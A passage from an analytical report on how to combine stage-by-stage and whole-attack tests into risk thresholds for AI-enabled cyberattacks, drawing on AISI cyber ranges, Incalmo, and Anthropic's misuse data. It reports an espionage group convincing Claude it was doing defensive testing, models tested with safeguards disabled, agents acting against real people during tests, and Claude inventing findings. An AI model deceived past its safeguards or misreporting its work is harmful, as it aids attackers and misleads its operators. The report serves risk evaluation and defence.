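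Whether a low success rate is a real barrier therefore depends on detection. In the next table, the thief can try to get in up to 20 times, but the first failure the company notices ends the attack. The thief still gets only one try at each of the other stages.

| Failures the company notices | Getting in, at 10% per try | Whole attack, no AI | Whole attack, Model A | Whole attack, Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
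| None | 88% | 28% | 32% | 88% |
| One in ten | 52% | 17% | 29% | 52% |
| Half | 18% | 6% | 22% | 18% |
| All | 10% | 3% | 16% | 10% |

Model A is more dangerous when the company notices at least half of the failures, but Model B is far more dangerous when the company notices few of them. A developer couldn't tell from the five success rates alone which model is more dangerous.

Retries help only if each new attempt could succeed where the last one failed. A 10% success rate might mean that one company in ten has a particular flaw. Trying that flaw 20 times against the same company gains nothing, because the company either has it or doesn't, but a thief willing to rob any company can try 20 of them and have an 88% chance of finding at least one with the flaw. Testers therefore need to report whether failures came from bad luck or from a target that the model could never have beaten.

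### When the bottleneck moves

Once one obstacle is removed, the next still limits the attack, so a large gain at one stage may help the attacker less than it appears to. If a model made getting in certain, the thief's chance of completing the attack would rise tenfold, but only to 32%, because reaching the data would still fail half the time.

The product already includes this limit. The minimum shows which stage is now the hardest, but it can stay the same even when a model makes the whole attack more likely to succeed. Model A raises the chance of getting in to 50%, the same as the chance of reaching the data. If a later model made getting in certain, the chance of the whole attack succeeding would double, but the minimum would stay at 50%.

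A fixed list of key stages is a worse choice because it goes out of date as models improve. If the list includes only initial access, a model that can complete that stage meets the threshold, and a later model that can also overcome the next obstacle gets the same verdict.

A stage's share of an attack's cost can also rise without the stage becoming any harder, because another stage has become cheaper. In Google DeepMind's survey, exploitation accounted for about 10% of an average attack's cost and delivery for about 8%. If a model made weaponization free, their shares of the remaining cost would rise to 15% and 13%, and both would count as bottlenecks under the 10% rule. Analysts should therefore recalculate the bottlenecks for each new model.

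### When attackers take another route

Attackers often have more than one way to reach a goal, so improving one route may not help them. Suppose a gang can get into a company by phishing for $20,000 or by exploiting a software flaw for $100,000. If a model cuts the cost of the exploit to $30,000, the average cost of the two routes falls from $60,000 to $25,000, but the gang saves nothing because phishing is still cheaper. If the model cuts it to $5,000, the gang switches to the exploit and saves $15,000.

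To estimate the cost of an attack, an analyst should add up the costs of the stages along each route and use the lowest total. Rodriguez and colleagues expect attackers to adapt as AI changes the cost of different stages. An average over their seven attack types would miss some of that adaptation because it would still count routes that attackers had abandoned.

A route that nobody uses yet can still matter to defenders. If the company blocks phishing, the gang's next option costs $30,000 instead of $100,000. The model has made email security less valuable to the company, even though the gang still pays the same today.

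Having several routes also raises the chance of success. If phishing works 40% of the time and exploiting a flaw works 20% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 52% of the time, provided that the two succeed or fail independently. When an attacker can try only one method, Murray and colleagues use the higher of the two chances, which is 40%.

Anterola and colleagues warn that treating several routes as one stage with a single low chance of success understates the risk. In the five-stage example, a model might give the thief a separate way in that works 30% of the time. The thief's chance of getting in would rise from 10% to 37%, and the chance of completing the attack from 3.2% to 12%, but a test of the original method would show no improvement.

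The minimum and the rule requiring all key stages both fail here, because they work only if attackers can't go around an obstacle. The product still works if the analyst combines the alternative routes before multiplying. Murray and colleagues do this for alternative techniques within a stage, but each of their scenarios follows a single overall path. They would need a separate scenario for a gang that gave up breaking in and bought stolen passwords instead.

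### When stages affect each other

Good work early in an attack can make the later stages easier. Suppose a model helps the thief only with research, raising the chance of success at that stage from 90% to 100%. If nothing else changed, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 3.2% to 3.6%. But better research might also show the thief which employee to deceive, and so raise the chance of getting in from 10% to 30%. The attack would then succeed 10.8% of the time, more than three times as often as without AI.

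Multiplying the stages' success probabilities can account for the effect of earlier stages on later ones, because each probability is conditional on what happened before. The analyst has to re-estimate the later stages whenever an earlier one improves. If the tests start every stage from the same prepared position, the average, minimum and product will all miss this effect.

Murray and colleagues allow for this effect when reconnaissance improves, but they treat each stage as a success or a failure, which they acknowledge leaves out differences in quality. For example, an attacker might get into a network but leave behind identifying information, making it harder to avoid detection later. Multiplying the results of separate tests would then overstate the danger.

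Testing stages separately can understate an attacker's chance of completing the whole attack. Suppose half of all companies have poor security at every stage and the other half have good security at every stage. An attacker might then pass each of two stages at half of the companies. Multiplying those two rates gives 25%, but the attacker would pass both stages at 50% of companies, because the same ones are weak at both.

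*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends Bayesian networks for representing such connections. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that lead to it. An analyst can enter a new test result for one variable and see how the probabilities of the others change. Murray and colleagues also used Bayesian networks, but linked each stage only to the one before it, which kept the number of estimates manageable.

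A more detailed network needs more estimates, and Jackson and colleagues concede that there may not be enough data to support it. They also note that someone must keep revising its structure as attacks change. For most stage tests, a few well-chosen links, such as the one between research and getting in, would probably be more useful than a complete network full of guesses.

### When defenders have the model too

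A model that helps the thief may also help the company. Suppose the thief uses Model A to get in, while the company uses the same model to halve both the thief's chance of reaching the data and the chance of copying it out. The attack then succeeds 4% of the time, close to the original 3.2%.

There is some evidence that defenders benefit. CSIS reports that AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. After OpenAI's models broke into its systems, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Finding and fixing flaws makes systems harder to break into, whereas faster investigation mostly limits what an intruder can do afterwards.

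Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their estimates, partly because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders will. Anterola and colleagues also set the benefit to defenders at zero, but then calculated how much this assumption mattered. Like other quantitative risk models, theirs multiplies the chance of success by the number of attacks and the damage each one does. They estimated, using illustrative values they chose themselves, that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year in harm.

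About 73% of that total came from phishing and other low-skill attacks, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defenders prevented three quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. If they prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain. The dollar amounts are too uncertain to use in a threshold, but the exercise shows that the answer depends heavily on which attacks defenders can stop.

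A rule that uses only tests of attacking skill can't account for defenders' use of AI. Multiplying the chances of success at each stage can, if the analyst estimates each chance against a defender who also has AI. But a developer has to decide on safeguards before knowing which defenders will adopt the model or how quickly. It is safer to judge the threshold on what attackers gain and to report the expected benefit to defenders separately. Otherwise, a developer could justify a release by counting on protection that many victims never receive.

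### One threshold or several

In *Attack Trees*, Schneier (1999) wrote that "security" has no meaning without questions such as "Secure from whom?" The same is true of an AI threshold. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a textbook passage on attack trees, recommends modelling as many types of attacker as are realistically needed.

Murray and colleagues' results suggest that no single stage would work as a trigger for every attack. In several of their nine scenarios, getting in was among the stages where AI raised the attacker's chances most, but in others the estimated chance of getting in fell. These estimates may be wrong in detail, but the same stage is unlikely to decide every kind of attack.

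In a single total for all attacks, common attacks can hide changes in rare ones. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, attacks that use chains of zero-days against well-defended organisations contributed only about $0.06 billion of the $67.9 billion total. If the added harm from those attacks increased tenfold, the total would rise by less than 1%. These are the attacks that most worry developers, but a threshold based on the total would barely detect the increase.

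Jackson and colleagues conclude that no single benchmark can determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. They recommend dividing a threshold into elements, such as the attacker's skill, the ability to find zero-days and the automation of a whole attack, and monitoring these together across several threat scenarios. They leave open whether to do this with one large Bayesian network or several smaller ones, though they expect researchers to begin with small networks for narrow questions.

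Jackson and colleagues also criticise strict yes-or-no cut-offs, since a model just below a line may be almost as dangerous as one just above it. Probabilities describe this uncertainty better, but a developer still has to decide how high a probability is too high to release a model. The researchers accept that this is a question for society, and that statistics can't answer it.

A cut-off also needs a margin for chance results, which is easy to get wrong. Anterola and colleagues propose a series of ability thresholds. A model reaches the lowest one when the lower end of a confidence interval for its success rate in a simulated network attack is above zero. They intend this to stop one lucky run from deciding the result, but with the type of interval they chose, a single success puts the lower end above zero however many attempts fail. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5%, for example, would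 avoid this problem.

The alternative is to have experts read a profile of all the stage results without combining them into a score. Experts can notice that two stages depend on each other or that attackers have another route, but outsiders can't easily check their reasoning. Jackson and colleagues similarly object that heat maps with high, medium and low ratings depend on subjective interpretation and are too coarse to show small changes.

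A set of conditions is easier to defend than a single score or a profile alone. Each condition would name an attacker, a type of attack and a change in that attacker's chance of success or cost per success. One condition might be that a ransomware gang becomes three times as likely to get from a first foothold to a company's data, and another that a beginner's chance of completing a phishing theft passes a stated level. Within each condition, the analyst would multiply the stages' success probabilities, allowing for retries and alternative routes. Meeting any one condition would be enough to cross the threshold, because severe harm from one kind of attack is unacceptable even if other kinds stay difficult.

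Having several conditions makes false alarms more likely. If ten independent conditions each have a 5% chance of triggering by mistake, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Developers can reduce this risk by repeating a test before acting on its result. They also need to watch for the opposite error, in which a model doubles attackers' chances in every scenario but never reaches the threefold increase each condition requires. An extra condition covering moderate gains across many scenarios would catch that case.

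## Testing whole attacks to check the sum of the stages

Multiplying the stage results gives a prediction for the whole attack. To check it, testers can build a simulated company network, called a cyber range, and have the model attempt the attack from start to finish. The two kinds of test can give very different results. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 11 of 12 hard single tasks but none of 13 whole attacks.

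### Small errors over a long attack

A model that completes each step of an attack 90% of the time will complete ten steps in a row only 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete all ten 90% of the time. The table extends the calculation to 32 steps, the length of one of AISI's simulated attacks.

| Success rate per step | All of 10 steps | All of 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 3% |
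| 95% | 60% | 19% |
| 98% | 82% | 52% |
| 99% | 90% | 72% |

Small gains at each step can therefore produce a large jump in whole-attack results, which a tester looking only at single steps might miss. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 95% to 99%, its chance of completing 32 in a row rises from 19% to 72%.

Recovering from mistakes helps as much as avoiding them. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time. If it notices every failure and retries once with the same chance of success, both tries fail only 1% of the time. Its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 90%, even though its success rate on each try is unchanged.

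A model has to notice an error before it can recover from it. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), a study for the National Research Council of Canada, tested six models on attacks of nine and ten steps in a simulated company network. Each model also checked whether its own steps had worked. These checks tended to be too optimistic. Some models accepted the creation of a file as proof that a program had run. An unnoticed failure is worse than a visible one, because the model continues the attack as if the step had worked.

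Even when the attacking models noticed a failure, they often changed tools but kept the assumption that had caused it, for example that one user's login details would work for another user. Most of the trouble came when they tried to obtain credentials or move between machines. When a human expert supplied the ten steps of the harder attack, no model reached the last three. Other AI models diagnosed most of these failures, and Lohrasbi and colleagues studied only the best run in each setting, so the results are better evidence of why models fail than of how often they fail.

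The risk of detection also compounds across steps. If each of 32 steps has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack, the attacker gets through unnoticed only 52% of the time.

A model can also do better on a whole attack than tests of the separate stages would suggest. In the Canadian study, Claude Opus 4.5 failed to extract credentials from a machine, switched to guessing passwords and achieved its goal. A test of credential extraction alone would have recorded a failure. An attacker may also skip stages. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress a different model had made against the same target.

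### What stopped models in early 2025

For *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025) built ten networks of 25 to 50 machines, including one modelled on the breach of the credit bureau Equifax. They gave three language models five attempts at each network. The best result was a single attempt in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet stole one of 25 files. Reconnaissance was the only stage the models could complete reliably.

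The models failed mainly by pursuing actions that couldn't help, such as trying to exploit flaws that weren't there, and by getting the details of useful actions wrong. In a later version of the paper, 47% to 90% of the actions in the best existing setup were irrelevant, depending on the model and the network. The models carried out 6% to 41% of the relevant actions incorrectly.

Long attacks also produced more information than the models could use well. One run of 108 commands left a record of over 150,000 characters, about a fifth of which were file paths from a single command. A clue found on one machine may matter only much later on another, and by then the model may have lost it.

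Singer and colleagues then built Incalmo, the toolkit that Anthropic described in its account of cyber testing. With Incalmo, the model chooses a broad action, such as scanning a network or moving to another machine, and ordinary software works out the commands and keeps an organised record of what the model has found. Models using Incalmo succeeded at least partly in nine of the ten networks, but fully in only five. When the researchers removed the broad actions but left the record-keeping in place, the models did not succeed in any of the networks.

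A later experiment was the most useful for judging whether stage results add up. In three networks, the researchers gave some of Incalmo's work back to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attack still succeeded in all three when the model took over only the movement between machines, but it failed in all three when the model took over all five kinds of action.

This is strong evidence against adding stage results, but is consistent with multiplying them. Suppose the model could do each kind of action half the time. With one action handed back, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 97% of the time. With all five actions handed back, each attempt would succeed only 3% of the time, and all five attempts would probably fail.

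Other failures were harder to predict from separate stages. Incalmo with the newer Claude Sonnet 4 reached at least one target in 37 of 40 networks. The other three required the model to scan once from outside the network and again from inside, and it didn't seem to allow for the two scans giving different results. A test that always started a scan from the same place would have missed this failure.

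Without Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 also tended to break into a machine again for each command instead of setting up a lasting connection. Repeating the break-in became less reliable as the attack grew longer. The installation and command-and-control stages were among those that needed the fewest resources in Google DeepMind's survey, but neglecting them was enough to spoil a long attack.

### The AI Security Institute's networks

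AISI built The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. It later built Zero Energy, a harder network that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research.

| Network | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
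| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None in the first report |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
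| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. If every step had been equally likely to end the attack, they would have averaged about 12. The second half of the attack may therefore contain a few hard steps, though seven runs are too few to be sure.

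In the same simple model, a small rise in the success rate per step can greatly increase the share of runs that complete the whole attack. Completing 32 steps in three runs out of ten takes a success rate of 96.3% per step, and completing them in six out of ten takes 98.4%. But with only ten runs, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported three successes for Mythos Preview and two for GPT-5.5, which is almost no evidence about which was better.

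The results also depend on how much computing an attacker can afford. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the first two networks, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the testers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, performance rose by roughly the same amount, with no sign of levelling off. AISI capped each run at 100 million tokens and expected Mythos Preview to do better with more. A run that stopped at step 18 may have used up its tokens at an obstacle the model could have overcome with a larger budget.

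Cooling Tower shows how a whole-attack result can mislead. Mythos Preview failed it at first because it got stuck on the ordinary IT systems that came before the industrial equipment, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 did too. Neither result was evidence about how well the models could attack the equipment itself. A separate test of the industrial stage could have shown in advance that little else would stop a model once it got past the IT systems. By May 2026, the newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack.

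Zero Energy was a harder test because AISI didn't plant a route for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the Astra models formed and tested their own hypotheses and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its networks before. AISI thought GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

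Single-task results for two of these models differed much less. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports their success rates on real software and hardware without planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol's were 14% on easy challenges and 15% on medium ones, while GPT-6 Astra's were 63% and 30%. The comparison is loose because the tasks and settings differ from AISI's. Still, compounding would produce this pattern, in which success on whole attacks jumps from 0% to 100% while success on separate tasks rises moderately.

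AISI has since tested models on three more networks with stronger security. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, but neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Developers can't recall a downloadable model or keep its safeguards in place, so its results on whole attacks show what attackers can already use.

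### The Cyber Weapon Index

In August 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen Hamilton published *The Offensive Frontier*, which ranks 18 American and Chinese models. The company let each model attack a realistic corporate network and scored it from the network's logs, not from the model's claims. Booz Allen sells cyber services, and the report urges the United States to invest faster in AI for both attack and defence, so the company has an interest in alarming results. Scoring from logs is still a strength, because models readily mistake failure for success.

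The report gives counts for most of the stages. The figure of seven in the table comes from subtracting the other counts from the 17 models that got in.

| Furthest point reached | Models |
|---|---|
| Full control of the network | 4 |
| Moving between machines | 4 |
| Obtaining credentials | 2 |
| Inside the network, but without credentials | 7 |
| Outside the network | 1 |

The largest group got in and then failed to obtain credentials, which was also a common point of failure in the Canadian study. A defender could reasonably conclude that protecting credentials would stop many of these models. Developers still shouldn't treat the seven as harmless, because a model that gets in has already done the job of an initial access broker.

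Booz Allen also states that only one model can carry out the full attack, although four took control of the network. It ran the test with and without login details, so the other three may have needed those details. An addendum covering newer models replaces some of the original rankings.

The index is less useful than the counts because it can give the same value to models that would help very different attackers. It averages a score for finding software flaws and a score for progress through the seven stages. Claude Mythos scored 74 and 86, which gives 80. A model with a perfect score for finding flaws and zero for using them in an attack would get 50, and so would a model that scored zero for finding flaws but completed every attack with flaws that other people had found.

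### What the simulated networks leave out

Most of these tests don't cover a whole attack. The tests on AISI's first two networks start after the attacker has gained access, so they omit what may be the hardest part. Zero Energy was meant to be stricter, but a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Although the models had no login details, they effectively started with a foothold.

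The simulated attacks are also short. Excluding SolarWinds' final stage, the average attack in Google DeepMind's survey would have taken one expert about 35 weeks, mostly to prepare malicious code and study the target. The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours. Completing it shows that a model can link many steps together, but requires little of the work that makes high-impact attacks take so long. Zero Energy comes closer to testing that work, because the models had to find a route themselves.

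None of the three named AISI networks has human defenders. Models lose no points for setting off alarms in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, and Zero Energy has automated security controls but no team that watches for intruders and responds. These tests can't show whether a model would stay hidden or keep its access. There is little good evidence on how much an active defender would change the results. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's settings during the attack. The company is promoting its own defensive technology, and the wide range mainly suggests that the outcome depends on the network.

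Real companies are larger and have cloud services and employees whose mistakes open new ways in. This makes them harder to search but may make them easier to enter. Singer and colleagues add that models may memorize published networks, as they have memorized some published challenges.

Making the tests more realistic can be dangerous. AISI once gave models internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the models took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work. Zero Energy had no internet access, which made it safer but less realistic.

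A network stops being informative once models always complete it. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%, and they don't show how much harder a network the model could solve. When models always succeed, cost can still distinguish them. The median cost of solving Zero Energy fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

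### Whether whole-attack tests can replace stage tests

A whole-attack test shows how the stages combine in the scenario it covers, so nobody has to choose an aggregation rule or guess how much good reconnaissance will help later. It also catches failures that occur between stages. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on individual tasks but fail to put them in order or to fix problems they caused. Irregular concludes that testing only single tasks underestimates the risk. But overlooking these weaknesses would make a model look more dangerous than it is. Single-task tests underestimate the risk when a model can find a way around a stage it fails.

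A whole-attack test covers only one scenario, which is both its strength and its limit. In April 2026, the same version of Mythos Preview could complete one scenario, The Last Ones, but not another, Cooling Tower. A developer with only the result from The Last Ones would have worried too much about some attacks, and one with only the result from Cooling Tower would have worried too little about others.

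A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is safe when a person is using it, because the person may be able to do the one step the model can't. Testers can allow for this by reporting how far the model got, but then they are reporting stage results again.

Stage results are also better than whole-attack results for predicting how much a model's success rate will rise if it improves at one step. Suppose one model completes nine steps 99% of the time and the tenth only 30% of the time, while another completes all ten 88% of the time. Both complete the whole attack in about 28% of runs. If the first model gets as good at its weak step as at the others, its success rate rises to 90%. If the second raises one step to 99%, its rate rises only to 31%. A defender can see from the stage results that the first model is one improvement away from being reliable, and which step to protect.

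So developers need to test both the individual stages and the whole attack, preferably in the same network. They could start the model at each stage with the earlier ones already completed, then multiply the success rates to estimate how often the whole attack should succeed. If five stages each succeed 90% of the time, the estimate is about 59%. If full runs succeed only 30% of the time, the model is having trouble between stages, perhaps because it forgets what it found or leaves itself in a poor position for the next stage. If they succeed 80% of the time, the model is probably finding routes that the stage tests don't cover.

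AISI plans a simple version of this for Zero Energy, with one test that starts outside the network and another that starts from a foothold inside it. If a model succeeded in 20% of runs from outside and 80% from a foothold, its chance of getting in would be about 25%, provided the foothold it gained was as good as the one AISI supplied.

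## Checking the analysis against attackers' real use of AI

According to Google DeepMind's cost survey, weaponization and reconnaissance take more than half the effort of an average attack. If that is right, attackers should turn to AI for those stages and gain most from it there. AI companies can check whether attackers use AI for those stages by looking at what they ask the models to do, but it is much harder to check whether attackers gain most there.

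### A year of banned accounts

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to show what the user was doing, summarised the activity in each and matched it to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time.

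The table matches some of these uses to the nearest stage of the kill chain. The match is only approximate.

| What attackers used AI for | Nearest stage | Share of accounts | Stage's average cost share in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing tools, mostly malware | Weaponization | 69% | 36% |
| Disguising files or code | Weaponization | 65% | 36% |
| Collecting data from a victim's machine | Actions on objectives | 56% | 18% |
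| Weakening security software | Several | 55% | not comparable |
| Moving between machines | Actions on objectives | 6.5% | 18% |

The most common use belongs to the stage with the largest cost share, as expected from the survey. But about 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, a coding agent, which people would naturally use for programming anyway. Guru and colleagues give no percentage for reconnaissance, the survey's other large bottleneck, so that one remains unchecked.

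AI help with avoiding defences appeared in 84% of accounts, more than help with any other tactic. This help saves attackers little money, so they probably value it because it prevents failures. Its frequency supports Rodriguez and colleagues' emphasis on evasion better than their own cost figures do.

Only 54 accounts used AI to move between machines. That could mean that movement is easy without AI, that AI is bad at it, or that most attackers never get that far. Suppose 100 people write malware with AI and ten of them get into a network. If seven of those ten then use AI to move between machines, they are 7% of all the attackers but 70% of those who got into a network. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator would need to know how many attackers reached each stage, which Guru and colleagues don't report.

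Over the year, attackers' use of AI moved slightly towards the later stages of an attack. Between the first and second halves of the study, searching for accounts inside a victim's network rose 8.9% and automated data theft rose 6.2%, while tool development fell 12% and phishing fell 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) presents this as a shift from gaining access to working inside the network. Guru and colleagues call it subtle, which seems fairer, because even an 8.9% rise means only about 109 uses in the second half for every 100 in the first.

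The fall in phishing is surprising, because in January 2024 the NCSC singled out reconnaissance and social engineering (deceiving people) as areas where AI made attackers more capable. Phishers may have switched from Claude to other tools. *AI Security Report 2026*, from the security company Check Point, describes phishing kits on sale with a built-in language model, so their buyers wouldn't need a Claude account.

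### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

Counts of techniques can't show how an attacker combined them. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The table follows Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

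| Phase | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and convinced Claude that it was doing defensive testing |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Almost nothing |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to a live attack |
| Obtaining credentials and moving through the network | Collected and tested credentials, and worked out what each one opened | Approved their use, especially on sensitive systems |
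| Collecting data | Extracted the data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented the whole operation | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

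It would be a mistake to use these percentages as the fraction automated in the cost formula, which would then put the campaign's cost five to ten times lower. They describe the AI's share of the work in this particular campaign, and a human team might have done much less work in total by trying fewer things against fewer targets. The attackers also had to build the system that directed Claude and check its results.

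The attackers had to check Claude's findings because it often exaggerated them and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but doesn't estimate how much time the attackers lost because of it.

The survey would also have poorly predicted where this group saved effort. It implied that weaponization would take the most effort, but the group relied mostly on freely available security tools and put its own development effort into connecting them to Claude. People would have had to repeat much of the work AI took over for every target, so AI probably helped the group mainly by letting it attack more targets in the same time. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups could now run similar campaigns. This may be possible, but the success of a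 well-resourced state group is weak evidence for it.

The group used 30 techniques, fewer than some accounts that Anthropic rated as low risk, yet it received the maximum risk score of 100. The campaign stood out because the AI linked the stages, chose the next step and acted without waiting for instructions. The version of ATT&CK that Guru and colleagues used, which predates the October 2026 additions, had no entries for this behaviour. The survey has a similar gap, since it assigns the whole cost of an attack to individual stages and none to coordinating them.

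### Evidence from other investigators

Research published in July 2026 by Check Point, which sells defences against cyberattacks, found that attackers had used AI in some form at every stage of an attack, from identifying targets to stealing data. A company executive said this didn't yet amount to fully autonomous hacking, according to Defense One's *AI can now power every stage of a cyberattack*. "In some form" could mean anything from translating a document to running the intrusion, so the finding is little help in locating bottlenecks.

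Two cases are more useful because they show how long the work took. Check Point's researchers at first thought that a team had spent several months on VoidLink, a toolkit for controlling infected computers. They later found that a single developer had produced its 88,000 lines in under a week with an AI coding tool. If the team had been three people working for three months, AI would have saved about 97% of the labour. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes a lone hacker who took 72 hours to complete an attack on cloud systems that would normally have taken weeks. Like Google DeepMind's survey, both comparisons depend on guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

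Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used ready-made software that directs AI agents through an intrusion. The software cost little to run and searched faster and more thoroughly than people do, but the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that Google has also seen attackers use groups of AI agents to speed up intrusions.

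The NCSC added that this activity is noisy and therefore easy to detect. An evaluator who recorded only the lower cost would overstate the gain, because each attempt is also more likely to fail against a watchful defender.

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published on 1 December 2026, draws on AISI's Zero Energy results. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its security standards. It expects that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and that openly available models will be similarly capable during 2027. This assessment relies on a laboratory test, so it isn't independent evidence that attackers gain as much from AI as the tests suggest.

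### Was finding flaws the bottleneck?

Rodriguez and colleagues list finding the flaw as a candidate bottleneck for zero-day attacks. AI has since made flaws much easier to find, so the 2026 figures offer a rough test of whether this step was holding attackers back. By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 publicly recorded vulnerabilities for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150 by another count. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searching. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

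If attackers exploited 1.4% of known flaws in both years, the number they exploited doubled along with the total, from about 670 to about 1,400. We would expect this rise if a shortage of known flaws had been limiting attackers, so the low share doesn't show that finding flaws was never the bottleneck. However, attackers might also have become faster at using the flaws that other people find.

Google's figures support the second explanation. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). At that rate, the yearly total would rise by about two thirds. Google attributes the increase to attackers quickly building exploits for selected high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in new zero-days. AI may be helping attackers identify flaws from published fixes. If so, defenders are doing the discovery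 for them, and AI is speeding up weaponization.

Attackers do exploit new flaws quickly. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). In November 2026, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical records system. Attackers began exploiting five new flaws within 24 hours of their official listing (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*).

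None of those flaws appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, so a count based on it would have missed them. The number of recorded flaws is also a doubtful basis for a percentage. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which raises the total without any change in the software. Attackers have also had less time to exploit a flaw recorded in November than one recorded the year before.

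Other evidence suggests that defenders have gained more from AI-assisted discovery so far. In July, VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 1% of the flaws discovered with AI (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). On 3 November, British officials still hadn't seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The increase in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described three weeks later is compatible with this, because those attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses.

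Ordinary criminals already had more published flaws than they could use, so finding new ones was probably not their bottleneck. The situation is different for an intelligence service that needs a secret way into one well-defended network. These figures are almost no guide to what limits it, because its zero-days become public only after someone else finds them or catches it using them.

### Why misuse logs mislead

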